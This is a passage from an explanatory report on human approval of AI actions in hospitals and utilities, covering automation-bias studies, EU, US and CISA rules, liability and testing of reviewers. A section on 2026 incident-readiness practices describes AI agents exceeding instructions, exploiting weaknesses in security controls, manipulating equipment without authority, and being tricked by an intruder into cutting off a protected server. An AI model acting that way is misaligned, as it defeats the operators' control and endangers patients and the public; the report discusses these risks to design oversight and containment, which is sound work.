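In one experiment in the analysis, people alone correctly identified 81% of birds in photographs, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect.

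If the software alone is better than an analyst at recognising a malicious file, requiring the analyst's approval may lead to fewer right decisions. If an analyst who can ring the ward is better at deciding about an intensive-care workstation, approval should help. But these expectations rest on averages in which most mistakes count equally. An approval step that prevents one dangerous isolation could be worthwhile even if it causes several needless rejections elsewhere.

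Later work disagrees about how general the result is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall disadvantage disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the disadvantage again in an almost entirely new set of studies of generative AI. People with AI still did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). AI agents found and read the papers for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

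*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The average effect was +0.30 when people received both explanations and this feedback, and −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. The first figure is uncertain (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), and none of the studies assigned feedback at random.

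Feedback may also help less than Berger and colleagues hope, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. But it takes little effort to try. When investigators establish whether an isolated workstation was infected, the hospital can send the result to the analyst who approved the isolation, who might otherwise never find out.

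### Two hundred approvals in a shift

An analyst who received 200 proposals in an eight-hour shift would have 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. The veterinary radiologists needed about that long for one X-ray, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial needed more than ten minutes a case. If a proper check includes a call to the ward and takes five minutes, 200 checks take almost 17 hours, so the hospital would need three analysts on the shift. A second human reviewer for every proposal would double the work.

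Suppose 150 of the proposals are to block outside addresses that nobody in the hospital uses. If the hospital pre-authorises those blocks, the analyst has 9.6 minutes for each of the other 50. Staff can review a sample of the automatic blocks later.

Asking people to approve fewer, better-chosen actions may do more than improving each screen. Even with the slower designs in the meal experiment, people followed 48% of wrong suggestions, down from 64%. A better screen also can't give an analyst time to ring 200 wards.

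Research on dividing tasks between people and AI gives this view some support. In the 2026 update, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this was an exploratory comparison between studies. Only 3 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, and their average effect was positive (+0.22) but could easily have been due to chance.

Showing analysts fewer proposals gives them more time for each one, but more time doesn't guarantee better checking. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists switched from right to wrong answers equally often with and without a countdown. Analysts who see fewer proposals also get less practice, and they may still stop checking if the remaining proposals are nearly always right.

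Taking choices away from operators can also make the job worse. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) had 274 people oversee simulated drones with an AI that recommended one, two, four or all six possible actions. The AI was never wrong, so people performed better when they could select only one action. But they felt less autonomy and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over time. A hospital that gives its analysts only an "approve" button could struggle to keep good analysts.

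None of these experiments gave the same operators 200 approvals on one shift and 50 on another, but a simulator study could. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, in which 92 participants, mostly engineering students, handled alarms with different kinds of support. A similar study with working operators could vary the number of approval requests, include some that should be rejected, and count how many of those the operators caught.

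## What law and official guidance require

The main official texts on AI in infrastructure call for human oversight, but none of them lists the actions that need an operator's approval. A water company or hospital still has to write its own rules for that. Under these texts, fewer legal duties often apply to AI that only advises a person than to AI that acts on its own.

### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

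In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), CISA and its co-authors come closest to setting a rule for when AI needs human approval. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

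For AI systems that change a controller's logic while the plant is running, the agencies recommend adding points at which a person intervenes, based on safety thresholds, readings from another sensor or a change in the state of the process. At a waterworks, for example, an AI model might adjust the chlorine dose by itself within a narrow range. It would have to wait for an operator if the dose it chose fell outside that range, if two chlorine sensors gave conflicting readings, or if the plant was starting up after maintenance.

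The agencies want owners to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners can switch back only if the product allows it, so they should negotiate contracts that let the operator disable AI features. Incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should also practise checking its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, because people remain responsible for physical safety whatever the software recommends.

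This guidance is voluntary. The agencies don't name specific actions or give figures for how certain an AI system must be before it acts alone. They advise owners to limit unsupervised active control, not ban it, and they don't explain whether isolating a pump controller from the network counts. One company could therefore let its AI system isolate the controller alone, while another following the same advice could have the system only suggest it to operators.

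In October 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition asked CISA to set mandatory security standards for OT, citing attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). But the proposed standards would cover equipment that federal agencies own, not municipal water systems.

### Which infrastructure AI the EU treats as high-risk

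The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals are not on that list, but AI in a medical device can also be high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, and so can software that triages emergency patients.

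The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples to accompany its draft guidelines.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Traffic lights that adjust to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
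| Software that warns a grid control room of a likely outage | No | It doesn't act by itself and is one precaution among several |
| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |
| Security monitoring of a grid's communication network | No | It serves only cybersecurity and is independent of the systems that control the grid |

The anomaly detector and the outage warning are hard to tell apart, since both find signs of trouble on the grid and leave the decision to an operator. The Commission reasons that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage, but an operator who believes it may switch loads needlessly, and one who has come to rely on the warnings may miss an outage the software fails to predict. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect the operator to catch either of the software's errors.

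The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component to keep the high-risk class from growing too wide. Software now has a safety function if its provider, the company that develops it or has it developed, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only to improve performance or automate work does not have a safety function. Providers therefore have considerable influence over whether their own products face the stricter rules.

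### Whether intrusion-response software is covered

Under recital 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. On a plain reading, software that resets a pump controller during a cyberattack is outside the high-risk rules, even if a mistaken reset could do serious harm.

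The exclusion may be incomplete. Recitals explain a law's provisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that they can't override those provisions. Under the amended definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, safety components also include those whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. That seems to cover software that could wrongly stop a town's water pumps.

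The Commission's example leaves the question open because the monitoring software it excludes only alerts staff and works independently of the systems that control the grid. Software that resets those systems is not independent of them. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists six safety functions from the draft guidelines, including controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function. Restarting a plant's safety controller might count as a safety function, although the law firm also reports that systems used solely for cybersecurity are excluded.

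A vendor can reasonably treat software sold purely for security as excluded for now. The exclusion is harder to claim for the kind of system Finner and colleagues favour, which corrects abnormal behaviour whether or not anyone has identified an attack.

Other EU law does apply to organisations that use such software. The 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires larger hospitals and utilities to manage security risks, handle incidents and plan for continuity, and requires their managers to approve the measures. It leaves the organisations to decide which responses need an analyst's approval.

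### What Article 14 requires, and from when

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
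- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A utility that gives the job to a trained analyst who isn't allowed to overrule the software would break this rule.

Neither article requires a person to approve each action. An AI model could set the chlorine dose in automatic mode as long as somebody can monitor it and stop it safely. When software identifies a person remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but it sets no such rule for infrastructure.

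The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it only requires providers to help overseers remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this focus on providers neglects causes in the design and in the deployer's workplace, and they question whether the law should regulate the bias itself. A vendor might try to comply by putting a warning on the approval screen, but Skitka's students had such a warning and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

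None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus delayed the start by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk AI in road traffic, energy and water, but left the oversight duties unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). AI in medical devices that need outside assessment has until 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities use them. A private grid company that buys a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

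One of the EU's reasons for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That time could still help oversight if the standards bodies use it to define how a provider should test whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

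### US rules on decision-support software in hospitals

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
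- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies these conditions. To make review possible, it recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how its method works and how they tested it. The clinician should also be able to see when patient information is missing.

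The FDA does not extend the exemption to software meant for time-critical decisions, because a clinician may not have time for that review. The 2022 version of its guidance gave alarms for stroke and sepsis as examples of software that remains a medical device. Hospitals can still use such software, but the FDA can require evidence of its safety and effectiveness.

Before the January revision, the FDA generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes it easier to sell software that works in recommendation mode.

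The FDA and the European Commission treat the human decision-maker differently. When a control room has ten minutes to act on an outage warning, regulation would be lighter under the Commission's example because an operator makes the decision. By the FDA's reasoning, the software would need closer examination because the operator has only ten minutes. The FDA's approach fits the evidence better because it takes into account whether the person has time to check.

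The FDA's approach doesn't apply to the security software on the intensive-care workstation, though. That software isn't a medical device, even if it delays a patient's dose by isolating the workstation.

### The 2026 incident-readiness practices

In October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US standards institute NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that exceed their instructions. It uses "super intelligence" to mean highly capable AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they "may also apply to deployers", which could include OT operators. The NSA (2026) goes further in its announcement and strongly encourages every organisation that uses these systems to adopt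 the practices.

A water company following the agencies' guidance would give an agent that can act on its pumps only the access it needs, and route any network connection through a monitored gateway. It would write down how it will respond to defined scenarios, build the means to enforce those responses automatically, and be able to block or terminate the agent quickly. These responses are pre-authorised actions against the AI itself. The company would also run drills, and strengthen the containment before restarting an agent that had caused an incident.

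The agencies also expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in security controls. A company that relies on a protected list should therefore have people and AI systems try to bypass it before the agent goes live. They would allow AI testers only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems, which rules out using them on a working plant.

The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set for it, such as manipulating physical equipment without authority. If a hospital's agent isolates a workstation it was allowed to isolate, but the apparent attack was a maintenance script, the agent has made an ordinary mistake. If the agent cuts off an infusion-pump server on the protected list, that could be a control incident. If an intruder tricked the agent into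 cutting off the server, the agencies would count the action as instructed, so the hospital would treat it as a cyberattack. A hospital should keep records of all three kinds of event because they could harm patients in similar ways.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by an algorithm alone, some required that officials be free to overrule it, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all these policies depend on people recognising an algorithm's mistakes, and that research shows people mostly can't do this reliably. People follow bad advice and override good advice.

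Green also objects that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. A government may adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend because an official will check the output. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score calculated by a secret method at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who checked the output.

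In a milder example from security software, Microsoft set a lower precision threshold for guided response because an analyst would approve each action. If analysts don't catch most of the extra mistakes this allows, their approval only makes a less accurate system look acceptable.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before it adopts the algorithm. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

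*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers a partial reply. It agrees that lawmakers often add a person without thinking through what the person can do, but argues that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. They can keep a service running when the system fails, slow down a hasty process, or give those affected someone to hold accountable. An analyst who rarely catches a wrong proposal may still get a ward working again after the software crashes. Lawmakers would need to specify which of these jobs the person has, because checking for errors well requires time and evidence, while taking over from a failed system requires practice.

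Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes institutional safeguards that include limited terms, collective decisions and review of the overseers themselves. This answers Green better than more training would, but collective decisions don't guarantee better checking, as Skitka's experiment with pairs showed.

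Green's remedy also suits infrastructure less well than government offices. An agency that rejects a risk score can usually keep making decisions as before, but a hospital that rejects automated responses may have nobody available overnight to stop ransomware. Evidence that approval doesn't work is therefore a reason to change the mode or narrow the action, but not always to remove the software.

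### Who is responsible when an approved action causes harm

Suppose the software proposes isolating the intensive-care workstation and wrongly reports that the one at the next desk works. The analyst approves the proposal, and a patient misses a dose and is harmed as a result. The analyst made the decision, but the vendor's software supplied the false information, and the hospital may have given the analyst too little time to check it.

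In most European countries, the patient could claim against the hospital for its staff's negligence. The patient may also have a claim against the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The maker owes the patient just as much even if a third party, such as the analyst, contributed to the harm.

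Proving a defect could still be difficult. If a vendor promises that nine in ten recommendations are right, one wrong recommendation doesn't show that the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

The person an organisation blames for a failure may not be the party that is legally liable. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. An analyst who has two minutes to review each proposal is in that position.

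Good records give some protection. CISA and its co-authors recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell the software's actions from the analyst's. The hospital should also keep what the analyst saw, including any false statement about the next workstation. Experts have not settled how to divide responsibility either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

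### Having a reviewer and showing that review works

Hospital B, in the earlier example, approved nearly all recommendations without reading them. It could still have a complete log, a clear job description and a trained analyst with authority to overrule the software. An inspector could find the problem by asking how many wrong proposals the analyst had caught, but would miss it by checking only that there was a reviewer.

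The AI Act mostly imposes the first kind of duty, although the word "effectively" in Article 14 leaves room for the second. The FDA's exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, not on whether clinicians do so on a busy ward.

Some industries already have to show that people can do the jobs they are assigned. In NUREG-0711, its review model for control rooms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to test the completed design with trained crews in a realistic simulator, against criteria set beforehand. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has a similar expectation for alarms that a plant relies on to prevent a major accident.

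A hospital could run a smaller test by planting 60 wrong proposals and 60 right ones over several months. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take analysts ten hours in total. If the analysts rejected 54 of the wrong proposals, their true rate of catching mistakes would probably be between 80% and 95%. The right proposals are equally important, because without them an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

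Such a duty could be hard for a small water company to meet, since it may have one person on call and no simulator. People may also check more carefully when they know that tests are under way. A regulator could start with the actions that would do the most harm if wrongly approved, and let small companies share test cases. If the operators failed the tests, the company would have to improve the approval step or stop counting it as a safeguard. It might allow only a narrower action, or return the software to alert-only mode.
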